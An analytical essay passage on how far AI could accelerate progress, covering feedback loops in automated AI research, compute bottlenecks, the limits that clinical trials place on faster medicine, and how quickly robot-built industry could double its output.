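Steps 2 and 3 have opposite effects, and which is stronger depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each sustained doubling of research labour. For the next doubling of efficiency to take as long as the last one, labour has to rise by a factor of 2^(1/r), while the loop always raises it by a factor of 2.

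| r | Rise in labour needed to keep the pace | Rise the loop supplies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.7-fold | 2-fold | Progress slows |
| 1 | 2-fold | 2-fold | Progress keeps its pace |
| 1.2 | 1.8-fold | 2-fold | Progress accelerates |
| 3.6 | 1.2-fold | 2-fold | Progress accelerates strongly |

When r is above 1, each doubling gives the company more researchers than it needs to keep pace, so the next doubling comes sooner. When r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last and the burst of progress fades. Forethought's researchers estimate that r is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, which implies about a 60% chance that progress accelerates.

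How sharply software progress accelerates also depends on a parameter p, which measures how much of the additional labour remains useful despite duplicated work and a shortage of experiments. Each doubling of software efficiency takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before. With r = 1.2 and an illustrative p of 0.3, the factor is 2^(−0.05), or 0.966. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient but shorten the time per doubling by only about 29%. Just above the threshold, then, the "explosion" accelerates progress only gently, and most of the speed comes from the initial jump when the new workforce arrives. The paper estimates that this jump would make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast as it was between 2020 and 2024, with a median of 8.

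Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates r by comparing how fast AI software has improved with how fast the number of researchers has grown. For large language models, the computing power needed to train a model to a given level halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, and the cost of running one halved about every 3.6 months from late 2021. The second figure overstates software progress, partly because hardware prices also fell. Adjusting for this and taking a value between the two gives a doubling of efficiency roughly every six months. If the research workforce had doubled once a year over the same period, r would be 2.

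Estimates of r based on past progress can be too low or too high. Efficiency figures leave out new abilities, such as the step from completing text to holding a conversation, and counting them would raise r. But researchers' computing power was also growing rapidly in those years, and if that produced some of the improvements, the same researchers would have made less progress on fixed hardware. The 2025 paper adjusts for the growth in computing power, with a good deal of guesswork. Algorithms also don't always keep improving. In a survey of algorithms across computer science, cited by Forethought, nearly half of the classes had gained almost no efficiency on large problems over several decades.

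### Three years, ten years and a thousand

Forethought's researchers ran the model many times with different values for the uncertain parameters. They estimated about a 60% chance that an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into that time. Both estimates apply only if full automation has already happened and nobody pauses to check the results for safety. The model also holds the number of chips fixed, although that number would probably grow. The researchers describe their work as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and do not put much faith in the specific numbers.

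Even the optimistic end of the model's range is far below a thousand years of progress. The model defines a year of AI progress as a tenfold rise in *effective compute*, which is the computing power used to develop AI multiplied by the efficiency of the software. The paper assumes that software efficiency could improve by another 6 to 16 orders of magnitude before it reaches the limits of any algorithm. That amounts to 6 to 16 years of progress in total, however fast it comes. Fitting thirty years of progress into one year would require either far larger efficiency gains or a major change of paradigm. A thousand years of progress at this rate would require effective compute to grow by a factor of 10^1,000, which is too large to be meaningful.

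But AI does not need a thousand years of progress of its own to supply other fields with a great deal of effort. Using an estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, the paper suggests that six years of AI progress could turn 30,000 machine researchers thinking at 30 times human speed into 30 million thinking at 120 times. In human equivalents:

- Before: 30,000 × 30 = 900,000 researchers.
- After: 30 million × 120 = 3.6 billion researchers, about 400 times as many as the world has now.

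If research effort jumped 400-fold, the idea production function used earlier would give about 70 years of progress in the first year and close to 130 in the first decade, ignoring duplication and every physical bottleneck. This calculation also leaves out that the machines would be considerably more capable than any human expert. A software explosion could therefore plausibly produce a century of progress in a decade, as MacAskill and Moorhouse describe, at least in fields where progress depends mainly on thinking. A thousand years of progress by the same measure would require effort to keep multiplying long after software had reached its limits, which would take more chips, power stations and factories.

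### The slow company

All of this depends on the jump at the start. Would 900 times as much labour really speed up AI research eightfold, when the number of chips stays the same? In 2025, Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, approached the question from the other end, by imagining a company with much less labour than today's. They compared three companies that each use the same total amount of computing, measured in years of work by an H100, a standard AI chip:

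| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to do research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Today's median | Today's mix | The world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing, in H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company of the near future. AutomatedCorp is the same company after full automation. Its machine researchers think 50 times as fast, so they experience a calendar year as 50 years, and the chips seem to them to run at one-fiftieth of the speed. SlowCorp's employees have a vast supply of chips but only one week to use them.

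Greenblatt and Lifland guess that SlowCorp would do badly, and that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp's progress. NormalCorp has 50 times SlowCorp's working time and 5 times its staff. AutomatedCorp has 50 times NormalCorp's working time and 50 times its staff, and nearly all of its staff are more capable. If going from SlowCorp to NormalCorp speeds research up tenfold, they argue, going from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp should speed it up at least as much, and their best guess is about 20-fold. Anyone who thinks that SlowCorp would do very badly but that AutomatedCorp would gain little has to explain why today's companies happen to have exactly the amount of labour beyond which more stops being useful.

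The comparison usefully replaces an unfamiliar question with a more familiar one, since most people in the industry have some idea of what their team could do in a week. However, it proves less than it seems to, because the two steps may differ for a good reason. Greenblatt and Lifland themselves point out that a wheat farmer with a hundredth of the water loses most of the crop, but one with a hundred times the water gains hardly anything.

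The bottleneck parameter θ from Jones's model puts numbers on this. Allowing for duplication as Greenblatt and Lifland do, each step multiplies useful labour by about 155. Suppose that labour and computing power matter equally at NormalCorp:

- **With θ = 0**, SlowCorp is about 12 times slower than NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp about 12 times faster. The symmetry holds.
- **With θ = −1**, SlowCorp is 78 times slower, but AutomatedCorp is only twice as fast.

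A person can consistently believe that SlowCorp would be hopeless and that automation would achieve little, if they think research labour is already at its useful limit. Greenblatt and Lifland reply that AI companies are unlikely to be at exactly that point, because the industry's computing power grew more than 10 million-fold between 2012 and 2025 and research kept advancing throughout. They also imagine aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people do. NormalCorp would look to these aliens like AutomatedCorp, and they would be wrong to conclude that it could gain little from its speed. The reply somewhat weakens the bare assertion that labour is at its useful limit, but it does not establish where the limit is.

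### Experiments need computing power

The objection behind this dispute is that AI researchers learn by training models, which takes chips, so a million brilliant researchers with no more chips than before would spend most of their time waiting to use them. Altman's list of limits centres on computing power, and OpenAI likewise calls it a gating factor that may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink.

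An episode at OpenAI in August 2026 suggests how scarce computing power already is. The company had restricted its Astra model to more secure environments because of the model's possible cyber capabilities, and in the following week the computing power used for reinforcement-learning experiments on models of that class fell by 59%. Researchers quickly moved other work onto the chips, offsetting about 85% of the decline, so they evidently had plenty of experiments waiting. In the company's November survey, the median researcher would have given up 40% of the team's headcount to keep the coding agents, but only 30% of its computing power, so computing power seems somewhat harder to give up than staff.

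Surveys about the pace of research suggest the opposite. The forecasters behind the *AI 2027* scenario asked AI researchers how much slower their work would be with a tenth of their computing power, and the answer was about 40%. If every further tenfold cut had the same effect, a researcher with one nine-hundredth of today's share would still work at about 22% of the present speed, and 900 times as many researchers would achieve a great deal. Forethought's paper reports that, with further assumptions, the forecasters arrived at a 21-fold speed-up of software progress. The extrapolation is the weak step, because a researcher can cope with a tenth of the chips by dropping the least promising experiments, but a nine-hundredth may be too few to run even the best one.

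METR's findings at Anthropic are also evidence against a hard limit in the near term. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the evaluators were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration there, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But evidence from a twofold speed-up cannot show what would prevent a twentyfold one.

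The proposed ways round the shortage mostly consist of getting more from each chip:

- **Choose better experiments.** TasteVal measures exactly this. If an AI learns as much as the best human expert from less than half the computing power, the same chips do more than twice the research.
- **Waste less.** A bug can ruin a training run that occupies thousands of chips for weeks. Agents that watch every run can catch it early, and OpenAI's already do this more reliably than most other work.
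- **Work at a smaller scale.** Researchers can test an idea on a small model and apply it to a large one later.
- **Use the efficiency gains.** When better algorithms halve the cost of training, they also halve the cost of experiments. At one doubling every six months, the chips that ran one experiment could run 64 of the same kind three years later.

A commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* gave a good reason to doubt the last two. Progress may depend on the number of experiments near the frontier, on models almost as large as the best ones. That number has not grown 10 million-fold since 2012, because the frontier models grew along with the supply of chips. Small experiments might not substitute for these larger ones. The commenter asked whether anybody could have invented reasoning models through endless trials on a model the size of GPT-2, which dates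 from 2019 and could barely stay on topic. The answer is probably no, because GPT-2 was too weak to show whether the method worked.

Another participant answered that an automated company could aim for a final training run about a thousand times smaller than the largest its resources allowed, which would leave enough compute for many experiments close to that size. He roughly estimated that this would set the company back a little over four years of algorithmic progress, which would be worthwhile if research then went many times faster. Neither side had data, but a company could test the question by recording which of its successful ideas had first worked on small models and how often small-scale results failed to carry over.

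Training time is a separate obstacle. If each new generation of AI takes four months to train, the loop can repeat only three times a year, however clever the researchers are. Forethought answers that developers could use part of the efficiency gain to train faster. An algorithm four times as efficient can train an equally good model in one month instead of a better one in four. Developers can also improve an existing model without retraining it from scratch, for instance by fine-tuning it further or giving it better tools. Forethought's broad conclusion still held when it included retraining in its model of the loop.

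Limited computing power seems likely to keep the speed-up well below what the number of machine researchers implies, but the evidence does not support a ceiling as low as twofold. Forethought's median of eight already allows for limited computing power. The largest source of doubt is that Forethought's formula, like MacAskill and Moorhouse's, sets θ at 0. If the true value is closer to −1, the loop could stall soon after it starts.

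### When it might happen

OpenAI has set itself a target of March 2028 for a system that works under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment. It met its research-intern goal on schedule, by its own measurements. The company has said it does not yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, set out the dangers at about the same time and called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily, so OpenAI could miss the date by choice.

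Outside forecasters give much later dates for a much broader achievement. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens within the century, the median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who are people with outstanding records of prediction, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

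A machine could meet OpenAI's definition while still being a poor barrister, negotiator or head of a hospital, and while people still chose its research questions. OpenAI's target date and the 2050 forecast could therefore both be right. But if automated AI research set off even the milder kind of explosion that Forethought describes, it would be surprising if the remaining office jobs took another two decades to automate. A forecaster who accepts 2050 presumably expects OpenAI to miss its target, the feedback loop of AI improving AI to weaken, or other professions to depend on experience that AI cannot acquire inside a data centre. The panel also answered before the mathematical results of August to December and before most of the measurements of AI research existed.

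## Biology and medicine

Predictions of very fast progress are harder to defend in biology than in AI research, because biologists have to wait for cells to divide, mice to age and patients to recover, while AI researchers can run their experiments in a data centre. Dario Amodei, who worked in biology and neuroscience before he turned to AI, still expects a tenfold speed-up in biology.

### Few tools, few inventors

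In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei estimates that biology produces about one major discovery a year, often a tool or technique, and that these discoveries drive more than half of the field's progress. His examples include genome sequencing, better microscopes, mRNA vaccines and CRISPR, which edits genes in living organisms. Such tools let biologists measure or change one thing at a time in a system where thousands of things happen at once.

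He gives several reasons to think that more intelligence would produce these tools faster:

- A tiny number of researchers find them, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill more than luck.
- Many could have come years earlier. Biologists had known of the bacterial system behind CRISPR since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool.
- The successful projects were often small or afterthoughts, so money was not the main obstacle.
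- Most of the discoveries do not depend on one another, so many teams can look for them at once.

Amodei concludes that people could make hundreds more such discoveries by making the right connections, and that powerful AI could make them at least ten times as fast.

The evidence is suggestive, but parts of it have other explanations. A scientist who makes one major discovery gets more money and better students, which makes a second discovery more likely. CRISPR was also harder to recognise in the 1980s than it seems now. Around 2005, biologists worked out what the bacterial system does by matching pieces of it to virus genes in databases. Those databases had been tiny twenty years earlier, so even a cleverer biologist in 1987 would have lacked the data.

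Amodei's tenfold figure also depends on his view that the rest of biology and medicine mostly follows from the major tools. If those tools account for half of all progress and arrive ten times as fast, while everything else keeps its pace, overall progress is only 5.5 times as fast (0.5 × 10 + 0.5). His view is plausible for basic research, where thousands of laboratories adopted CRISPR within a few years, but each new medicine still needs its own trials.

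### The compressed century

If the assumption holds, medicine would make a century's progress within 5 to 10 years of the arrival of powerful AI. Amodei admits that his list of what this would include rests on no rigorous method:

- prevention or treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease, perhaps except fast-evolving infections such as drug-resistant hospital bacteria
- a fall of 95% or more in cancer cases and deaths
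- prevention of most genetic disease, and cures for most people who already have one
- prevention of Alzheimer's disease, though perhaps not repair of existing damage
- cures for most mental illness, including depression, schizophrenia and addiction
- much better treatment of diabetes, heart disease and autoimmune disease
- control over weight, appearance and reproduction
- a human lifespan of about 150 years

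Two of these predictions can be checked against the trends he cites. Cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year. If that continued for a century, they would fall by 87% (0.98^100 ≈ 0.13). A 95% fall would take 148 years, so his cancer prediction requires more than the century of progress it is meant to illustrate.

Life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 years in the twentieth century, and he extends the trend to 150. But he acknowledges that the earlier rise came mostly from preventing early deaths, often in childhood, which is a different task from slowing ageing. He also notes that nobody may know within the ten years whether a treatment has worked. Waiting to see whether it lets 60-year-olds reach 150 would take 90 years.

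Researchers would therefore need a *biomarker* of ageing, a measurement that shows within months whether a treatment is working and stays reliable once people start designing drugs to improve it. TechSpot's *An AI-developed drug appeared to make patients biologically younger* (2026) reports early evidence that rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's lung drug, appeared to improve such markers. Nobody knows yet whether such an improvement predicts a longer life. In sick patients, the markers might improve simply because the disease does.

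People who follow the drug industry closely tend to be more cautious than Amodei. In *Top 12 AI Drug Discovery Signals Of 2026*, Dogum describes a surge of investment, including $5 billion for the company Isomorphic, but is "highly doubtful" that AI will cure most diseases within ten years.

### Why ten and not a hundred

Amodei is open to the idea of a thousand years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years, though he grants that it may sound absurd. He is very sceptical of a hundred years of progress in one year, even though that is the same average pace as a thousand in ten, because each attempt at an experiment takes a minimum time. Researchers cannot deduce some things, so they have to try them, see what goes wrong and try again.

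Suppose a new tool needs five successive rounds of animal experiments, each lasting six months. The tool then takes two and a half years to develop, however clever its inventors are. A thousand teams working in parallel could finish a thousand tools in that time, but they couldn't finish the first one any sooner.

Delay also limits how many discoveries can build on one another. If each tool takes two and a half years, a decade allows four generations of tools, each using the one before. If human biologists need 25 years per generation, as they did with CRISPR, they would take a century to produce four generations and would produce forty in a thousand years. Under these invented but not unreasonable numbers, a decade could match a millennium in the number of discoveries but only a century in how far they build on each other. The more progress in biology depends on long chains of discoveries,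 the closer the speed-up stays to tenfold.

### Thinkism

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of the magazine *Wired*, had argued 16 years earlier that progress would not be instant, in *Thinkism* (2008), a post on his blog, The Technium. He imagined that an AI smarter than any human appears on 12 February 2045, the 97th birthday of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, and wrote that "not much" would happen the next day.

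Kelly used the word "thinkism" for the belief that thought alone can solve problems. His main counterexamples were cancer and ageing. He argued that nobody can find out how a cell ages by reading everything ever published, because most of the necessary experiments have not been done, and experiments on living things take days, months or years. He did not think simulation would remove the delay, because researchers would have to test the simulated cell against a real one, which grows at its own speed.

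AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, supports part of Kelly's argument because its speed depended on earlier experiments. One step in the scenario that Kelly mocked was an AI solving protein folding within hours. AlphaFold now predicts the shapes of many proteins in minutes, but it learned to do so from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over roughly half a century.

Amodei has often heard biologists object that AI can analyse data better but cannot produce better data. He replies that they are picturing the wrong kind of AI. He has in mind a virtual biologist that designs and runs experiments, either by controlling laboratory robots or by telling people what to do, as a professor directs graduate students. It would also invent new ways to measure things and learn more from the first round of experiments, so fewer rounds would be needed.

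Kelly and Amodei disagree less than they seem to. Kelly hoped that AI would speed up discovery significantly and denied only that it would be instant, which Amodei also denies. They leave open how many rounds of testing a problem needs and how short each round can become. The number of rounds is hard to estimate in general, but there is a well-documented case that bears on how short they can become.

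### Two days out of 342

Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus on 11 January 2020. Moderna finished designing its vaccine two days later and gave the first volunteer a dose on 16 March, according to fact-checkers at Gigafact. The US authorised the vaccine for emergency use on 18 December, as announced in *Moderna's mRNA Vaccine Against COVID-19 Receives FDA Emergency Use Authorization* (Bancel, 2020).

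| Step | Dates in 2020 | Days | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing the vaccine | 11 to 13 January | 2 | 0.6% |
| Making the first batch | 13 January to 7 February | 25 | 7% |
| Shipping it and preparing the first trial | 7 February to 16 March | 38 | 11% |
| Early trials and preparing the large one | 16 March to 27 July | 133 | 39% |
| Large trial, up to the first result | 27 July to 16 November | 112 | 33% |
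| Final analysis and application | 16 to 30 November | 14 | 4% |
| Regulator's review | 30 November to 18 December | 18 | 5% |

A superintelligence that designed the same vaccine instantly would have saved two days out of 342, or 0.6%. The project was unusually fast, but UNC Health Talk's *The Tale of mRNA* points out that the COVID-19 vaccines still went through every usual stage of clinical trials.

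Some of the other 340 days could be saved. Better factories could make the first batch sooner, and better planning could have the large trial ready to start as soon as the early results come in. The large trial is harder to shorten. About 30,000 people received either the vaccine or a placebo, in two doses 28 days apart, and the researchers counted infections only from two weeks after the second dose. So 42 days had to pass before a participant's infection could count. Then the researchers had to wait for enough people to fall ill. By the first analysis, 95 people had fallen ill, 90 in the placebo group and 5 in the vaccine group, which means the vaccine prevented about 94% of cases. A trial with more participants would have reached 95 cases sooner, but greater intelligence would not have made each participant catch the virus any earlier.

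A rough lower limit under the rules of 2020 might look like this:

- 30 days to make and deliver the first batch, about half the actual time
- 42 days for an early trial, enough for two doses and an immune response
- 88 days for the large trial, because US regulators wanted about two months of safety data after the second dose
- 3 days for analysis and review

The total is 163 days, about half the actual time. This assumes that 30,000 people volunteer at once and that enough of them are exposed to the virus. Going much faster would require regulators to accept less evidence or a different kind. Amodei thinks they arguably should have approved the mRNA vaccines in about two months instead of nine. But Scientific American's *Moderna COVID Vaccine Becomes Second to Get U.S. Authorization* noted at the time that quick authorisation complicated the trials still under way, since people in the placebo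 group now had good reason to want the real vaccine.

The example is unfair to Amodei in one respect, because his argument is mainly about how soon tools like mRNA technology arrive, and the 342 days measure how long it took to use one. Moderna needed only two days to design its vaccine because it had spent about ten years developing that technology, and research on related viruses had already shown which protein to target. If faster research had produced the same tools in 2010, they could have helped with every later vaccine.

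### What would make trials shorter

Most medicines take far longer to develop than a pandemic vaccine. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) cites an estimate of up to 15 years and $2.6 billion per drug. According to Insilico, a traditional company takes 2.5 to 4 years to get from the start of a project to a molecule ready for safety testing. Eliminating that stage would cut 15 years to 11 at best, a speed-up of less than 1.4 times.

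A larger gain could come from fewer drugs failing in trials. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* lists figures from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for the three phases of human trials. Phase 1 tests safety and dose in 20 to 100 people, and about 70% of drugs pass. Phase 2 tests whether the drug seems to work in up to several hundred patients, and only about a third pass. Phase 3 compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in 300 to 3,000 patients, and 25 to 30% pass. Out of 100 drugs that enter trials, about 70 reach phase 2, 23 reach phase 3 and 6 succeed. If better biology doubled the pass rate in phase 2, about 12 would succeed.

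Amodei expects better drugs to need shorter trials. He argues that much of the delay in trials comes from testing drugs that barely work. The average cancer drug extends survival by a few months and has significant side effects, so it takes a huge trial to show that patients are better off.

Statistics support him on this. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drug's effect, a trial needs roughly

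n = 16 × (σ/δ)²

patients in each group, where δ is the average improvement and σ measures how much patients vary. If the drug improves patients by a fifth of σ, the trial needs 400 people per group. If it works four times as well, 25 are enough, because the effect enters as a square.

But a large effect doesn't make rare side effects easier to detect. If none of n patients has a particular reaction, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. Ruling out a reaction that harms one patient in a thousand therefore takes about 3,000 patients, however well the drug works. It can also take years if the harm appears slowly. Regulators accept more uncertainty for a fatal disease than for a rash, so Amodei's argument applies most strongly to highly effective drugs for deadly conditions.

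### Drugs designed with AI

By October 2026 the FDA had not fully approved any AI-designed drug, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The two most advanced candidates had reached phase 3 trials, and at least one other had failed early.

| Drug and condition | Trial | Patients | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib, psoriasis | Two phase 3 trials | 693 and 1,108 | Clear or almost clear skin in about 70%, against 11 to 13% on placebo and 30 to 32% on an older pill |
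| Zasocitinib, psoriasis | Phase 3, against a rival drug of the same type | 606 | Completely clear skin in over 35%, against about 14% |
| Rentosertib, lung scarring | Phase 2a, 12 weeks | 71 | Lung capacity up 98 ml on the highest daily dose taken at once, down 20 ml on placebo |
| Rentosertib, lung scarring | Phase 3, 52 weeks | 320 planned | First patient dosed in September 2026 |
| VRG50635, the nerve disease ALS | Early-stage trial | Not given | Failed |

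Atta (2026) reports in *Once-Daily Pill Zasocitinib Clears Psoriasis at Toughest Sites* that zasocitinib did better than both comparators on every measure, and that more than 90% of the patients who responded still benefited after 60 weeks. HCPLive (2026) and Dermatology Times' *Once-Daily Zasocitinib Rivals Injectable Biologics for Skin Clearance, Phase 3 Data Show* (2026) describe the comparison with the rival drug. Serious side effects occurred in 3% of patients on zasocitinib and less than 1% of those on placebo.

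Zasocitinib is also a good test of how far a large effect shortens a trial. With success rates of 70% on the drug and 12% on a placebo, about a dozen patients per group would usually have been enough to show that the drug works better. Its developer, Takeda, enrolled 1,801 patients in the two main trials because it also had to compare the pill with an older one, look for side effects and find out whether the benefit lasted. The first phase 3 results came in late 2025, and the FDA's decision is due in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). Moderna and the regulator went from first phase 3 results to a decision in 32 days. Faster paperwork could shorten zasocitinib's wait of more than a year without any change in biology.

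The extent of AI's contribution to this success is disputed. Nimbus, the company that discovered zasocitinib, combined machine learning with physics-based simulations, and there is no agreed definition of an AI-discovered drug.

Rentosertib has a better claim to the label because Insilico used AI both to choose the protein it blocks and to design the molecule. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that this took about 18 months and that a safety trial in 78 healthy people followed. Insilico Medicine (2026) says its projects now take 12 to 18 months on average to reach the same point, with only 60 to 200 molecules made and tested in each.

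The evidence that rentosertib works is much weaker. The phase 2a trial divided its 71 patients among four groups, so each result in the table comes from about 18 people. AJMC gives a 95% confidence interval of 11 to 186 ml for the improvement on the drug, and of −116 to 76 ml for the change on placebo. A rough calculation from these intervals puts the difference between the groups at 119 ml, with a range from −11 to 248 ml, so it could be due to chance. Some patients stopped treatment because of liver damage or diarrhoea, and the investigators called for longer trials in more varied patients. The phase 3 trial will be one, but it will follow each patient for a year, two thirds as long as the whole design process took.

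Bilodeau writes that few AI-designed drugs have entered trials, and that those that did have tended to do better than traditional drugs in phase 1, though this advantage might not last. That pattern might be expected because phase 1 mostly tests the molecule, whose properties a designer can control, while phase 2 tests whether blocking a particular protein helps patients with a particular disease. Even a well-designed molecule fails in phase 2 if the theory of the disease is wrong. *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026) reaches the conclusion stated in its title.

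Faster drug design may even lengthen the queue for clinical trials. Pearlman (2026), in *The Power of the Gatekeeper*, compares phase 2 to a single toll booth fed by seven lanes of traffic, where a Ferrari gets through no sooner than an old Toyota. He draws on an essay by the biotech investor Bruce Booth, who thinks a large increase in new candidates will worsen the industry's productivity problem. More trials can run in parallel, but each needs doctors, money and patients, and a rare disease may not have enough patients for ten trials at once.

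### More ideas than experiments

Before a drug reaches patients, robots could relieve part of the same shortage. In 2020 Benjamin Burger, Andrew Cooper and colleagues at the University of Liverpool reported that a mobile robot ran 688 chemistry experiments in eight days, working more than 21 hours a day. It found catalyst mixtures six times as active as the ones it started with. Newer systems combine more steps of the research. *Autonomous scientific discovery* (Guo, Di and colleagues, 2026) reviews systems that read the literature, propose a hypothesis, plan and run an experiment, and use the result to choose the next one.

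Automation of this kind increases the number of experiments more than it shortens each one. Suppose an experiment takes three days of cell growth and one day of handling, and nights and weekends add three idle days. A robot that works round the clock removes the idle days and most of the handling, which cuts the total from seven days to a little over three. A hundred robots could run a hundred such experiments at once, but each would still take at least three days. This fits Amodei's picture, in which work can be done in parallel but a fixed delay remains. Unlike Amodei, Guo and colleagues expect people to go on choosing the problems and judging the results.

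Scientists in most laboratories now develop ideas faster, but their experiments still take as long as before. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study Google published in September, surveyed more than 600 scientists and analysed 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models. Nearly half of the scientists used AI every day. On average they reported saving almost seven hours a week, and they put most of that time back into research.

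A scientist who can do 40 hours of work in 33 can do about 20% more research in the same week. That is a substantial gain from tools only a few years old, but it is far less than a tenfold increase, and progress would rise by less than research effort. The scientists also estimated the savings themselves, in a study by a company that sells the tools.

The survey also found that the bottleneck was moving, with scientists reporting a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and substantial time spent checking AI output. Kelly's argument predicts such a backlog when thinking gets easier and experiments do not. More robots and laboratories could clear it, but Codreanu and colleagues also found a tilt towards safer questions, which equipment would not fix. If that tilt lasts, it could undermine Amodei's forecast more than the backlog, because the kind of discoveries he is counting on have often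 come from projects that looked unpromising at the time.

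## Robots that build factories

After an experiment confirms that an idea works, somebody still has to manufacture the result. The world has about 1.5 billion motor vehicles and builds about 90 million a year. If every car factory switched tomorrow to a perfect car designed by an AI, replacing the old vehicles would still take almost 17 years. Faster research shortens that wait only if it leads to more factories, or to factories that produce more.

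An *industrial explosion* is rapid growth in physical production once robots and factories can build more of themselves. In the Forethought podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill divide it into three phases.

At first, people still do the physical work but AI directs it. An AI that sees through a worker's headset could, for example, talk a former office clerk through wiring a machine tool. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar argued that this alone could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. In Kording and Marinescu's baseline, unlimited intelligence raises output at most 2.8-fold with today's technology, so most of a tenfold rise would have to come from new equipment and methods.

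Robots then replace the workers. They mine ore, make parts, assemble more robots and build the factories, power stations and chip plants that the next robots need. In the last phase, machines assemble products atom by atom.

A robot factory that builds a copy of itself doubles output without any new ideas, while AI research depends on discoveries that keep getting harder. This is one reason to agree with Davidson and MacAskill that the case for a self-reinforcing loop is stronger in industry than in software.

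### How fast output could double

The most detailed estimate comes from *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), which uses US government statistics. Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, assumes that AI can do all human cognitive work, and therefore operate robots, but that technology otherwise stays as it is. The estimate starts from *input-output tables*, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, such as the electricity and ore that go into aluminium. Companion tables list the machines and buildings that each industry owns. Binder calculates that production would double about once a year if robots did all the labour and all spare output went into expansion.

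Suppose the machines and buildings in a simplified economy are worth $100 trillion, and in a year they produce another $100 trillion of goods after covering materials and wear. If all of that becomes new machines and buildings, the economy doubles in a year. If people consume half of it, the economy grows 50% a year and doubles in ln 2 ÷ ln 1.5 ≈ 1.7 years, or about 20 months, which matches Binder's figure for an economy that reinvests half its output. The United States today consumes about four fifths of its output and spends most of the rest on replacing worn-out equipment, because there would be nobody to run additional machines.

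Construction time slows this growth. Suppose the economy would double every year without delays, but each factory takes two years to build. The economy would then double every two years. At that rate, it was half its present size when work began on the factories opening today, so they add capacity half as fast as they would without the delay. With a nine-month delay, doubling would take about 17 months. When Binder includes actual construction times, the doubling time is well under two years.

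Davidson and Hadshar also estimated that fully automated industry could copy itself about once a year with current physical technology. They expected this time to shorten as manufacturers gained experience, and eventually to reach weeks or days with much smaller machines. Solar panels are the usual example of such learning. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, their price per watt has fallen more than 200-fold since 1976, while installed capacity has grown more than 100,000-fold. Capacity therefore doubled about 17 times, and the price fell by an average of 27% each time.

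If robot industry took one year to double at first, and that time then fell at the same rate as solar panel prices, ten doublings would take three and a half years and the tenth would take only three weeks. This stretches the evidence, which is about price and not construction time. A cheaper factory does not necessarily open sooner, because concrete still has to set and engineers still have to test the equipment.

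MacAskill and Moorhouse give a wider range. They look at how fast companies now build factories and robots, and infer that output could double every few years or even every few months. They add that, at its fastest, output could double in days or weeks, because living things copy themselves that fast. Duckweed, a small floating plant, can double in about two days using sunlight, air and the minerals in pond water. This proves that physics allows very fast copying, but nobody knows how to build a car plant that can copy itself so quickly.

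These differences matter a great deal over many doublings. The Epoch AI report *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. About 3.6 billion people work worldwide, 225,000 times as many, so a stock of 16,000 robots would need nearly 18 doublings to match the human workforce in number.

| Starting stock | Doublings needed | At one year each | At one month each |
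|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 17.8 | 18 years | 18 months |
| 3 million | 10.2 | 10 years | 10 months |

A robot that works as fast as a person, but for 160 hours a week, does as much as four people working 40 hours each. The number of robots would then have to double two fewer times to match the workforce's output. But most robots cannot yet do much of the work this process requires.

### What robots can do now

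On 10 November 2026 Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5, a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) describes a proof of concept on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. A humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed them. It succeeded 96% of the time, but Google DeepMind did not disclose how long the trial lasted, how many attempts it included or how fast the line ran.

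A failure rate of 4% may be too high for a factory. If that rate is per bracket, all the brackets in a set of ten would be right only 66% of the time (0.96^10), and somebody would have to correct the other sets. The job is also narrow. BMW has given its humanoids similar work. *Humanoider Roboter sortiert bei BMW künftig Bauteile* (Christa, 2026) describes the robot Figure 03 sorting parts at the company's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. This work supplies an assembly line but doesn't include any assembly.

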